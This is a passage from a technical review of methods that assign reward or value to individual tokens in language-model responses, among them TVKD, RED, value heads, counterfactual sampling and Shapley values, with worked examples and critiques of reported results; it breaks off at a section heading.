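Information about a response's prospects may well exist elsewhere in a model. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for individual neurons that predict value, which it defines as the chance that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from a given point. Its theoretical argument, which it presents as motivation rather than proof, starts from the same link between logits and Q. Its definition is useful for testing highlights because anyone can estimate this chance by letting the model finish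 the response many times and counting the successes. For the photosynthesis sentence, one could sample continuations from before and after "chlorophyll", score them with a reward model, and check whether the average score rises when the value computed from the logits does.

Another check, which takes less computation, is to compare the change in value with β times the log-ratio. If reward arrives only at the end, the two should be equal at every token except the last. Computing both takes little extra work when the reference model is available. Disagreement at those earlier tokens means that the value from the logits is not the soft value of such a reward. The log-ratio would have given the same highlight wherever the two agree, without the problem of the constant.

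### Accuracy below a coin toss

Kwon and colleagues tested whether their scores favour the responses people preferred. For each response, they summed the token scores and, separately, the tokens' log-probabilities. The preferred response scored higher in 25.82% of cases with changes in value and in 19.56% with log-probabilities, or 19.72% after adjusting for length. They take this as a sign that the teacher's value function estimates human preference more accurately.

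All three figures are far below the 50% that guessing would achieve, and the paper does not explain why. For a closely related measure, it describes the usual procedure of counting the test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward, which gives no reason to expect such low figures. Length could partly explain the result for raw log-probabilities, because every extra token lowers their sum and people often prefer long responses. But adjusting for length barely changed the result.

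If the figures are correct and ties are rare, log-probabilities would predict human preference better than changes in value, provided that the response with the lower total is always chosen. That rule would be right 80.44% of the time with log-probabilities and 74.18% of the time with changes in value. Log-probabilities are also an odd baseline for a DPO teacher, because DPO training uses log-ratios against a reference model. With log-ratios, the DPO model in the number-sorting example ranked most held-out pairs correctly, though on different data.

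Beyond the photosynthesis example, Kwon and colleagues measured how far each student's value function diverged from the teacher's on preferred responses from the training set. The divergence was 1.202 for the TVKD student, about 3% lower than the DPO student's 1.245. They used KL divergence, which compares probability distributions, but a value function gives a single number per prefix, so the size of the gap depends on how one converts the values into distributions. By this measure, TVKD brought the student only slightly closer to the teacher than DPO did, much less than the three matching words out of three in the photosynthesis figure would suggest.

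### Better students

TVKD improves students. A 1-billion-parameter Llama student with an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher scored 3.97 on MT-Bench with TVKD and 3.70 with ordinary DPO, while the teacher scored 5.74. On a second preference dataset, HelpSteer2, the student scored 3.98 with TVKD and 3.77 with DPO. Other combinations of teacher and student gained less, between 0.01 and 0.11. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the smallest of these gains may be noise.

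The teacher's preference training seems to add something useful to its logits. In another experiment, apparently on HelpSteer2, a teacher trained with supervised fine-tuning but not DPO produced a student that scored 3.73, no better than ordinary DPO without a teacher.

The training hardly uses the individual token scores, so it gives little evidence that they are sound. For each response, Kwon and colleagues multiply the student's log-probability by β and subtract the sum of the teacher's token scores, weighted by a setting called α. The loss depends on how much higher the result is for the preferred response than for the rejected one. When the token scores are summed, the teacher's intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The value of the prompt is the same for both responses, so it cancels when they are compared. The teacher therefore contributes one number per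 pair, the difference between its final values for the two responses.

Suppose a response has three tokens and the teacher's value starts at 0. If the value then goes to 3, 1 and 2, the token scores are 3, −2 and 1, and a highlight picks out the first token. If it goes to −1, 4 and 2, the scores are −1, 5 and −2, and the highlight picks out the second. Both sets of scores add up to 2, so both would train the same student. The teacher's number affects how strongly the student learns from a pair, equally across all the tokens in that pair. The student's benchmark results therefore can't show which highlight is right.

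The cancellation also conflicts with the method's theoretical guarantee. Kwon and colleagues use potential-based shaping to argue that the teacher's contribution leaves the best policy unchanged. But the end state of a response includes all its tokens, so the guarantee holds only if every finished response has the same end value. In that case, the teacher's contribution would cancel out of every pair and the student would learn nothing from it. The gains must therefore come from differences between end values, and those differences can change which policy is best.

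Kwon and colleagues also replaced the value with other quantities computed from the teacher's output. The AlpacaEval column in the table gives win rates against the student trained with the soft value, so that student's own entry is 50 by definition.

| Quantity | Changed by a constant added to the logits? | Preferred response ranked higher | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the token | Yes | 18.29% | 3.61 | 37.18% |
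| Log-probability of the token | No | 18.31% | 3.43 | 32.50% |
| Probability of the most likely next token | No | 28.86% | 3.79 | 36.07% |
| Lead of the most likely next token over the second | No | 30.23% | 3.90 | 48.81% |
| Average logit, weighted by probability | Yes | 30.23% | 3.45 | 49.42% |
| Soft value | Yes | 30.23% | 3.97 | 50.00% |

The lead of the most likely token over the second depends only on probabilities, not on the constant. Even so, it raised the student's MT-Bench score most of the way from 3.70 to 3.97 and nearly matched the soft value on AlpacaEval. The weighted average logit moves with the constant exactly as the soft value does, but it left the student worse off than ordinary DPO on MT-Bench. We would expect the opposite pattern if the constant held valuable information about preferences. These are single results on noisy benchmarks, so the constant may still have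 some use, but they give little reason to rely on it.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy or badly estimated value function could disrupt training and produce a worse student. They say they did not test weak or mismatched teachers and that the method's robustness in such cases is unclear. They discuss these limitations only in terms of the student's performance, not how a wrong value would affect the highlights. Even a perfectly trained student's highlights would not show that the value was wrong.

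Other work shows that the gap between better training and reliable highlights is not peculiar to TVKD. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlignDistil*, built a teacher that does give the student a separate signal at each token. They trained one model with ordinary DPO and a second, "reverse" model on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. At each position the teacher's logits are

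DPO logits + weight × (DPO logits − reverse logits).

If the DPO logits for two tokens are 2 and 1, the reverse logits are 1 and 2, and the weight is 0.5, the teacher's logits are 2.5 and 0.5. The first token's probability rises from 73% under the DPO model to 88% under the teacher. The student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities at each position. Adding a constant to all of either model's logits doesn't change these probabilities.

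When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own responses, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.45%, compared with 14.35% for ordinary DPO. In a smaller experiment, training was more than twice as fast as with a single reward number per token. They tested only models of about 1.5 billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues give more weight to positions where the DPO model and the reverse model disagree more about the next token, because such positions may have a key influence on the final reward. Colouring a text by this adaptive weight could give a reasonable-looking highlight. However, a student can also do very well on the benchmark when every position gets the same weight. With a constant weight of 2, the student reached a win rate of 25.17%, compared with 21.16% for the adaptive weight in the same kind of training. Zhang and colleagues still prefer the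 adaptive weight, because the constant weight made responses almost twice as long and moved the student further from the DPO model.

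## A reward model scored word by word: differences between prefixes

A standard reward model gives only one score per response. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, divide a response's score among its tokens by also scoring every prefix. Each token receives the change in score it brings:

token score = R(prefix with the token) − R(prefix).

RED (reward redistribution) needs no further training. A reward model computes an internal state at every token, and the small layer that normally scores only the last state can score the others too. One pass through the response therefore gives a score for every prefix.

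### The answer about Mickey Mouse

In the paper's example, someone asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The reward model gives a score of 0.8 to the response "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator of Mickey Mouse". Ordinary training assigns the whole 0.8 to the marker that ends the response. RED gives "Yes" the highest token score and the other tokens smaller positive or negative scores. Li and colleagues consider this right because they think "Yes" matters most to the overall score.

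The paper's introduction describes the token scores as adding up to 0.8, the score of the full response. Under the paper's own derivation, they add up to that score minus the bare prompt's score, because the intermediate scores cancel. Suppose the reward model scores the bare prompt 0.3, the prefix ending in "Yes" 0.9, the prefix ending in "Disney" 0.7 and the full response 0.8. The changes are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5. The total is 0.8 only if the bare prompt scores zero.

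The prompt's score is the same for every response to that prompt, so it doesn't affect which response wins. But it does affect the highlight, because it is subtracted from the first token's score. If the bare prompt had scored 0.9 instead of 0.3, "Yes" would have scored zero. Preference data contain no empty responses, so the colour of "Yes" depends on a score that was never checked during training.

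### Better students, again

RED is potential-based shaping in which Φ is the reward model's score for an unfinished response and zero for a finished one. Since every finished response has the same Φ, RED doesn't change the best policy, as Li and colleagues argue. But this guarantee holds for any Φ, even if the prefix scores are random numbers, so it isn't evidence that they are meaningful.

Students trained with RED often do better. Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on questions from the Nectar dataset using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The average reward on test questions was 3.475 with RED and 1.455 without it. On summaries of Reddit posts, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.222 with RED and 0.218 without it.

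They also added random noise to the token scores and adjusted the last score to keep the total unchanged. Even when the noise varied as much as the scores themselves, training with these scores still beat ordinary PPO. Noise of that size would rearrange the colours of many heat-maps, so a student's progress is weak evidence that a heat-map highlights the right tokens.

Li and colleagues note that nobody has correct token scores to compare theirs with, so they asked 20 people to judge ten scored responses each. They said the scores for the most important words were reasonable in 97% of the responses. This is evidence that the scores are plausible, but the paper doesn't report showing anyone shuffled scores for comparison, so it is hard to know how readily people would have accepted those too.

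### Scores that training never checked

The standard training loss uses only the scores of complete responses. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can minimise this loss while giving unfinished responses any scores. Many sets of token scores therefore add up to the same totals, as with potential-based shaping.

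In their extreme case, the reward model gives every unfinished response zero and produces its real score only at the last token. RED would then colour only the end of the Mickey Mouse answer. Another reward model might jump to 0.8 at "Yes" and stay there, yet give every complete response the same score as the first model.

RED's highlight may also be unfaithful to the reward model's judgement. The model uses only its output at the last token to judge a complete response, while RED builds the highlight from the outputs at earlier tokens, which play no part in that judgement. The internal states behind those earlier outputs do feed into the final state, but a state can carry information forward without producing a sensible score of its own.

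The theorem describes what training permits, but a real reward model may behave better because the same layer is applied at every position and some prefixes, such as "Yes" here, could be complete responses. To test this, Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of human-written summaries and cut most of them short. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair, and the researchers compared these choices with the reward model's, leaving out ties.

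| Share of the summary shown | Agreement between people and reward model |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

The model agreed with people no better than chance until it saw the whole summary, but these percentages are very rough because each row has only about ten pairs. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that people find half-written summaries hard to compare, which may explain some of the disagreement.

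Using a reward model to steer another model's writing provides more evidence about prefix scores, since steering can only help if the scores contain some information. At each step, a method called ARGS scores the prefix that each likely next token would create, adds a multiple of this score to the token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. On Reddit summaries, Rashid and colleagues measured an average reward of 1.57 with ARGS and −0.11 for text sampled without guidance. Some of this gain may come from always picking the top token instead of sampling. In English-German translation, where both methods picked the top token, ARGS lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, but this drop is smaller than the error margins of about 3.5 points.

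Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found mixed results in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. They used ARGS to steer Qwen3-1.7B and had a separate reward model rate the responses. The average rating rose from −6.47 to −3.51 on harmful requests but fell from 1.81 to −9.57 on the general instructions of AlpacaEval. Prefix scores from an ordinary reward model are evidently not always arbitrary, but scores that help on one task may not help on another.

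### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to include prefixes in the training data. If people preferred one response to another, they treat the first 20 tokens of the preferred response as preferred to the first 20 tokens of the other, and do the same at other lengths.

This means that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two prefixes' scores into the probability that a response starting with the first beats one starting with the second. If responses that start with "Yes" win 90% of their comparisons with responses that start with "No", "Yes" should score 2.2 higher than "No". An opening that doesn't help predict which response wins gets no advantage.

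However, the forecast is about the responses in the dataset, so if the people or models who wrote "Yes" also tended to write better explanations, "Yes" gets credit for those explanations too. A highlight on "Yes" would then accurately show that the forecast rises there, but not that anyone liked the word itself.

Steering with the new reward model raised the average reward on Reddit summaries to 2.36, or to 2.06 when decoding always picked the top token, as ARGS does. For dialogue, the average reward improved only slightly over ARGS, from −0.97 to −0.88, with standard errors of about 0.19.

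### Matching only the average

Hu and colleagues train a separate value model instead. They add a small layer, called a value head, to a language model so that it forecasts the reward at every token. They trained it on about 117,000 responses scored by an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

The usual loss trains the forecast at every prefix to match the reward of the full response. Hu and colleagues object that a prefix's value should be an average over its possible continuations, whereas each training example shows only one. Their loss therefore requires only the average forecast across a response to match its reward. If a three-token response has a reward of 2, forecasts of 1, 4 and 1 give zero loss because they average 2, whereas the usual loss is zero only when all three forecasts are 2.

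The objection is weaker than it looks. Suppose half the responses that start with "Yes" score 2 and the other half score 0. Under the usual squared-error loss, the best forecast after "Yes" is 1, the average over continuations. But long prefixes rarely occur twice, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. Hu and colleagues found that forecasts trained this way barely changed after the first few tokens.

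Their own loss brings back the problem that Rashid and colleagues described. It allows forecasts of 0, 0 and 6 for the three-token response, which give all the credit to the last token. The last forecast doesn't have to equal the reward either, so the changes between forecasts may not add up to it. Tests are therefore needed to show whether the forecasts mean anything.

Hu and colleagues tested them by inserting the nonsense phrase "Banana elephant purple." at various known positions in 200 responses from each of two datasets. They then measured how many standard deviations the forecasts on the inserted tokens fell below those on the rest of the response. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B on ShareGPT, a collection of user requests.

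| Position of the nonsense | Usual loss | Loss on the average |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.23 | 2.09 |
| 25% | 1.20 | 4.53 |
| 50% | 1.28 | 4.80 |
| 75% | 1.68 | 4.78 |

The new value model marked the nonsense much more clearly everywhere except at the start. It also marked subtler damage more clearly. An empty but grammatical sentence scored 2.36 standard deviations below the rest, compared with 1.04 under the usual loss, and a repeated sentence scored 1.79 below, compared with 0.69.

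But this test penalises a good forecast. Nonsense in the middle of a response spoils all of it, so the expected reward should fall there and stay low. Suppose a forecast is 1 before the nonsense and 0 from then on. The other tokens average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the nonsense tokens are only one standard deviation below them. Hu and colleagues count a detection only when the gap is larger than one standard deviation, so this forecast would fail. A gap of 4.8 standard deviations is possible only if the forecast mostly recovers after the nonsense.

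The new value model therefore seems to rate the text near each token more than it predicts how the response will turn out. Colouring each token by its forecast could still make a useful highlight. Applying RED's subtraction to the forecasts would be a mistake, because the first ordinary word after the nonsense would get a large positive score as the forecast recovered. The tests also lack harmless insertions, such as a correct but unexpected remark, so they don't show whether the model reacts to bad text or surprising text.

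Steering Qwen3-1.7B with the new value model raised the average AlpacaEval rating to 5.53, compared with 3.13 for the usual loss. On harmful requests, the figures were 16.25 and 12.99.

### Sampling what happens next

The most direct way to find out whether a token changes the expected outcome is to force that token, let a model finish the response many times, and compare the average reward with the average when the model chooses some other token at that point.

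Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, call the difference the counterfactual token value. Let p be the probability of the token, Q the average reward after it, and Q′ the average reward after the alternatives, weighted by how often the model picks them. Sampling from the prefix without forcing anything gives an average V that mixes the two:

V = pQ + (1 − p)Q′.

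It follows that Q − V = (1 − p)(Q − Q′), so the counterfactual value is

Q − Q′ = (Q − V) / (1 − p).

Suppose a token has a probability of 60%. Responses that contain it are correct 80% of the time, and responses that contain an alternative are correct 30% of the time. Then Q is 80%, and V is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. The difference Q − V is only 20 percentage points because 60% of the unforced samples also contain the token. Dividing by 0.4, the probability of the alternatives, gives the full difference of 50 points between the token and its alternatives.

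Cheng and colleagues studied GRPO, which pushes the probability of every token up in a correct answer and down in a wrong one. They sampled 256 continuations from before each token and 256 from after it. They also measured token probabilities before and after a training step, and found that nearly half had moved in the opposite direction from the one GRPO pushed them. The share of tokens that became more probable was very similar in correct and wrong answers.

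Their explanation, the cancellation hypothesis, is that raising or lowering a token's probability in one place does the same to that token elsewhere in the batch, mainly where the model was unsure of it. For tokens that appear in both correct and wrong answers, the increases and decreases cancel, while tokens more typical of correct answers keep a net increase. GRPO would thus favour more useful tokens even though it has only one reward per answer.

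The sampled values support this. In both correct and wrong answers, tokens that became more probable had a higher average value than tokens that became less probable. The gap was largest among the roughly 40% of tokens where the model was least certain what to write. It shrank or reversed when nearly all the answers were correct or nearly all were wrong.

These results are averages over many tokens, and the method is much less precise for a single one. If about half the continuations succeed, the difference between two averages of 256 continuations each has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. Dividing by 1 − p raises this to 11 points for a token with a probability of 60%, and to 440 points for one with a probability of 99%. The second estimate is useless, because the quantity can't exceed 100. When Cheng and colleagues vary the amount of sampling, they plot the gap between their two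 groups in thousandths, or tenths of a percentage point. Detecting a difference that small at one token would take hundreds of thousands of continuations.

The tasks were mathematics problems with a right or wrong answer, but a reward model could score the continuations instead. Sampling could also show how accurate a learned value head is. Cheng and colleagues had no value head to test, since GRPO doesn't use one. Hu and colleagues had value heads but thought sampling from every prefix would take too much computation. For a 300-token response, sampling 256 continuations from each prefix means generating about 77,000. Sampling only before and after each of five highlighted tokens and five random ones would take about 5,100, and would be enough to show whether the highlighted tokens change the outcome more.

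The result depends on which model writes the continuations. A strong model may correct a mistake, so the same wrong token lowers the score less than it would with a weak model. If the highlight is meant to explain how the student's response came to be good or bad, the student should write the continuations.

### The token that causes an error and the token that reveals it

Comparing prefixes locates where a score changes, which can be well after the token responsible. Suppose a student multiplies 17 by 6 and writes "10 × 6 + 7 × 6 = 60 + 48 = 108". The mistake is "48", since 7 times 6 is 42. The last step, from 60 + 48 to 108, is correct arithmetic.

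In this invented example, the reward model scores a correct final answer 1 and a wrong one −1, and the working has little effect on the score. Of the student's continuations from just before "48", 95% end correctly, compared with only 10% from just after it, because the student rarely corrects the error.

| Prefix ends with | Reward model's score | Change | Average reward of continuations | Change |
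|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + | 0.7 | | 0.9 | |
| 48 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| 108 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.0 | −0.2 |

RED marks "108", where the reward model's score drops sharply, while sampling marks "48", where the chance of a correct answer was effectively lost. If the student corrected such slips half the time, sampling would split the blame between the two tokens, because the average would fall to about 0 at "48" and then to −1 at "108".

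"108" better shows what the reward model reacted to, but someone correcting the student needs "48". Rewording an answer can also move the highlight, even when the claim stays the same. If the Mickey Mouse answer had begun with "Walter Elias Disney was indeed" instead of "Yes", the reward model could not have detected the agreement before "indeed".

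## Removing or replacing tokens in a reward model's input

Prefix differences rely on a reward model's scores for unfinished responses, which are not checked during ordinary training. One can avoid these scores by removing or replacing a single token in the full response and measuring how far the score drops. The model then produces its score at the end of the response, as it does when it judges. But the tester has to choose what, if anything, to put in the token's place, and that choice can change the highlighting.

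### One token at a time

Before a language model does anything else with a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, replace one embedding with that of a "null" token, which should carry no content, and define

token score = R(response) − R(response with the null token in place of the token).

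If a response's reward drops from 2.0 to 1.4 without "sunlight", that token's score is 0.6. A negative score means the token lowered the reward. The null token is the padding token, which developers use to fill short texts to a fixed length. In Qwen models it also separates documents during pre-training, but it almost never occurs inside a response.

Process-to-Token (P2T) is a method for training student models on maths problems. Its teacher is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution for correctness, so it is value-trained only in a loose sense.

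Exact scores would require one extra run of the reward model for every token. P2T instead estimates all the scores from one forward run and one backward run. The backward run computes the gradient, which is how fast the reward changes as each number in an embedding changes. P2T multiplies the gradient by the difference between the token's embedding and the null embedding. This assumes that the reward changes at a constant rate between the two embeddings.

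That assumption can fail badly. Let x run from 0 at the null token to 1 at the real token, and suppose the reward is 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))). The reward is 0.993 at the real token and 0.007 at the null token, so the exact score is 0.99. But the estimate is only 0.07, because the curve is nearly flat at the real token. Wu and colleagues report no comparison of their estimates with exact replacement. Anyone highlighting tokens by P2T score could check the ten strongest by exact replacement, which would take ten extra runs.

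The scores did help in training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average accuracy of 48.0% on seven maths benchmarks with GRPO alone, 50.6% when every token also received the reward of its step, and 53.8% when P2T divided that reward among the tokens. The choice of null token made a considerable difference:

| Null token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Average of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5% |
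| All zeros | 51.4% |
| Marker that ends a turn in a conversation | 50.3% |

With the end-of-turn marker, the student did no better than with step rewards alone. Wu and colleagues explain that the marker signals a finished response, which the reward model has learned to judge, so it adds information to the text instead of removing some. The zeros and the average embedding are artificial inputs that did not appear in the model's training. This explanation is sensible, though it again concerns training and not the faithfulness of a highlight.

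P2T also takes the absolute value of each token's score, so the training doesn't distinguish tokens that raised the reward from tokens that lowered it. The most influential tokens get the largest share of the step's reward or penalty. If a step has a reward of −1 and its two tokens score 0.6 and −0.2, the first token gets three quarters of the extra penalty, even though the reward would have been lower without it. A version that kept the signs reached only 52.6%. Colouring a text by P2T's training weights would show how strongly each token affects the score, but not in which direction.

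### Every subset of "I like apples"

Removing a single token shows its effect only when all the other tokens are present. The Shapley value takes into account the token's effect in every possible combination with the others. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. Here the players are tokens, and the earnings are the reward model's score.

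*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates token replacement with the response "I like apples", which has a reward of 2.1. The example replaces tokens with a mask token and gives an invented reward for each of the eight possible texts.

| Visible tokens | Reward |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
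| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

The Shapley value of token i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [R(S and i) − R(S)],

where n is the number of tokens and the sum runs over every subset S of the other tokens. The fraction has a simple meaning. If one uncovers the tokens one after another in random order, it is the probability that exactly the tokens in S are already visible when i appears.

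For "I" there are four subsets:

- nothing visible: 1/3 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.100,
- "like" visible: 1/6 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.067,
- "apples" visible: 1/6 × (1.3 − 1.2) = 0.017,
- both visible: 1/3 × (2.1 − 1.7) = 0.133.

The sum is 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples", and the three values add up to 2.1, apart from rounding. (Two of the intermediate steps printed in the paper don't match its own table, but the final values are right.)

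Single removal gives 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, which add up to 2.4, more than the total to be divided among the tokens. Uncovering the tokens from left to right gives 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2. Left to right is one of six possible orders. It resembles the prefix differences in the previous section, except that the later tokens are masked instead of missing.

### Repetition and negation

The advantage of Shapley values is clearest when either of two words in a response would earn the reward on its own. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 to any response that contains "safe" or "harmless", and 0 to all others. The student writes "The product is safe and harmless." Removing either word alone leaves the reward at 1.0, so both words score zero and the heat-map is blank, even though the whole reward depends on them.

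With Shapley values, whichever word is added first raises the reward from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each word comes first in half the orders, so each scores 0.5. If the student had used five such words, each would score 0.2, so the colour would get fainter as the response became more repetitive.

Now suppose that two words matter only together. A reward model gives 1.0 to a response that contains both "not" and "dangerous", and 0 if either is missing. Removing either word lowers the reward by 1.0, so single removal gives each word a score of 1, and the two scores add up to twice the reward. In the Shapley calculation, whichever of the two words is added last raises the reward from 0 to 1.0. Each word is last in half of the orderings, so each again scores 0.5.

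Shapley values are the same whether either word alone is enough or both are necessary. Removing one word at a time does distinguish these cases, because each word scores 0 when either is enough and 1 when both are necessary.

A real reward model would probably also react to "dangerous" on its own. Suppose it gives a score of −1 if only "dangerous" is visible, 0 if only "not" is visible, and 1 if both are.

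| Case | Only the first word | Only the second word | Both | Scores by single removal | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "safe", "harmless" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| "not", "dangerous", needed together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| "not", "dangerous", with a penalty for "dangerous" alone | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

In the last row, "dangerous" has a Shapley value of zero because it lowers the reward by 1 when it appears before "not" and raises it by 1 when it appears after. A reader who saw no colour on "dangerous" would conclude that the word doesn't matter, which is wrong in both cases.

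No single number per token can express such relationships. A separate number for the pair can:

interaction = R(both) − R(only the first) − R(only the second) + R(neither).

The interaction is −1 for "safe" and "harmless", 1 when both words are needed, and 2 in the last row. A negative interaction means either word can substitute for the other, and a positive one means the words work together. A 300-token response contains 44,850 pairs, so one would normally compute the interaction only for pairs that look suspicious, such as a negation and the word it applies to.

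### Fewer subsets

Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of tokens, and the number of subsets doubles with each token. Three tokens require 8 scores, 20 tokens about a million, and 300 tokens about 2 × 10^90, so computing exact values is impractical for a long response.

A simple way to save work is to divide the response into larger pieces. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses single tokens for very short responses, phrases for medium ones and sentences for long ones. A score for a whole sentence can't show which word within it mattered.

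They also use Owen values, which require sorting the pieces into groups. To compute a piece's value, one varies which members of its own group are present, while each of the other groups is kept or removed whole. The number of scores needed then grows with the square of the number of pieces instead of doubling with each added piece.

Koo and colleagues also use Owen values and say that these provably equal Shapley values, but the two differ in their own example. If "I" and "like" form a group, the Owen values are 0.30, 0.60 and 1.20, while the Shapley values are 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17. The difference can be larger. Suppose a third word, "secure", also earns the full reward on its own. The Shapley values for "safe", "harmless" and "secure" are then a third of the reward each. If "safe" and "harmless" form a group, their Owen values are a quarter each and the value for "secure" is half, so the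 grouping alone makes "secure" twice as dark as two equivalent words.

LIME, which Koo and colleagues test alongside Shapley values, hides random sets of tokens and fits a sum of token scores to the resulting rewards. *TokenShapley* by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaces the language model with a nearest-neighbour model, for which exact Shapley values take little compute. The values therefore describe the nearest-neighbour model, and they score words in source documents, not in the response.

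Cao and colleagues give an example of Shapley scores on a film review. The student continues "While some scenes were" with "initially disturbing to sit through", then calls the story "deeply powerful and moving". The reward comes from a classifier that recognises positive reviews. "Moving" scores 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, while the words of "disturbing to sit through" add up to −3.2. "Sit" accounts for −1.8 of that, and "disturbing" for only −0.5. A human reader would have expected "disturbing" to count for more than "sit", but the highlight could still be faithful, since the classifier may react to the idiom "sit through".

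Even the sign of a token's score can depend on the reward assigned to an empty response. Cao and colleagues define this reward as zero, whatever the reward model would have given. Suppose a response has ten tokens, and the model would give 3.0 with all of them blanked out. In each order, the first token added is then credited with an extra 3.0. Every token comes first equally often, so all ten scores rise by 0.3. The ranking stays the same, but a token that should have scored −0.2 scores 0.1 instead, and its highlight changes colour.

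Students trained on Shapley scores usually improve, but not always. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the average reward rose from 1.60 to 4.35 on summaries of Reddit posts and from 6.93 to 7.31 on instructions. Scoring single tokens took so much more computation than a method based on attention that it gained less reward per hour. Scoring phrases gained more reward per hour than the attention method.

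Koo and colleagues got more mixed results. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, Shapley scores raised the win rate against the untrained student from 48.7% to 53.95%, with almost no change in average reward. On UltraFeedback, they lowered the win rate from 57.64% to 53.81% but raised the MT-Bench score from 7.17 to 7.81. Combining Shapley and LIME scores, with weights chosen by an automatic search, raised the win rates to 56.28% on the helpfulness data and 64.82% on UltraFeedback. Adding attention scores to the mixture reduced them to 51.00% and 59.64%. The search could have given the attention scores a weight of zero, so it evidently missed better mixtures. Koo and colleagues say it had too few trials.

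Before training, they also use a softmax to turn the token scores into positive shares. So a token with a negative Shapley value still receives a positive share of a positive reward, and the student's success can't confirm that the negative scores were right.

### Damaged sentences

Removing or replacing a token usually produces text that is no longer normal. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "This movie is great", which becomes "This movie great" without "is". If a reward model gives the shortened sentence a lower score, "is" gets highlighted, even though it conveys little about the film. The score may have dropped only because the sentence is ungrammatical. This is especially plausible for reward models, since people generally prefer grammatical responses.

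In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) show a similar effect with a comma. A classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 97.9% probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 89.0%, although the opinion is the same.

If changing one token lowers the score, the model's output does depend on that token. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept this for any given trained model. They object that readers expect a highlight to reflect what the model has learned from its data. A model trained without mask tokens has learned nothing about them, so its response to one depends on arbitrary factors such as its random initialization.

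Their example is a classifier trained to rate single words as positive or negative. Hiding the only word always leaves a lone mask token, and the classifier's rating of that token is arbitrary. Each word's score is its own rating minus the mask token's rating, so two classifiers that agreed on every real word could still produce different highlights. Similarly, adding a constant to a teacher's logits changed the photosynthesis highlights without changing the teacher's judgements.

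Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing or replacing tokens, using classifiers for film reviews and for logical relations between sentences. They altered 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured how much accuracy dropped, assuming that a smaller drop means the altered text is less unfamiliar to the classifier. Replacing tokens with a mask token and blocking the model's attention to them worked best. Deleting the tokens was up to about 5 points worse, and setting their embeddings to zero was up to 10 points worse. Fluent replacements were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. But accuracy is an unfair measure for fluent replacements because they can reverse the meaning of a sentence, in which case the classification should change.

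The same reward model can therefore produce quite different scores for the same word. The table shows invented rewards for the response "Bleach is not safe to drink", which has a reward of 2.0.

| Replacement for "not" | Reward | Score of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ("Bleach is safe to drink") | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| Padding token | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| "never" | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| "perfectly" | −3.0 | 5.0 |

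All four scores are accurate, but they measure different effects. The score for "never" shows that the model's output depends little on which negation the student used, and the score for "perfectly" shows that it depends heavily on whether there is one. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over three replacement methods, which makes them less dependent on any one method, but an average over these four rows would not measure any of the four effects. A heat-map should at least come with a note of what replaced the tokens.

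Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to add a second copy of every example to the training data, with most of its tokens removed and the same label. Accuracy on complete text fell by only 0.7 points on average, accuracy on text with tokens removed rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

One could train a reward model on preference pairs with random tokens masked in both responses, keeping the person's choice, as Rashid and colleagues do with prefixes. The model would learn how likely a response is to win given only its visible tokens. But this produces a new teacher, and its highlights may not explain the judgements of a reward model already in use.

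### Fluent replacements

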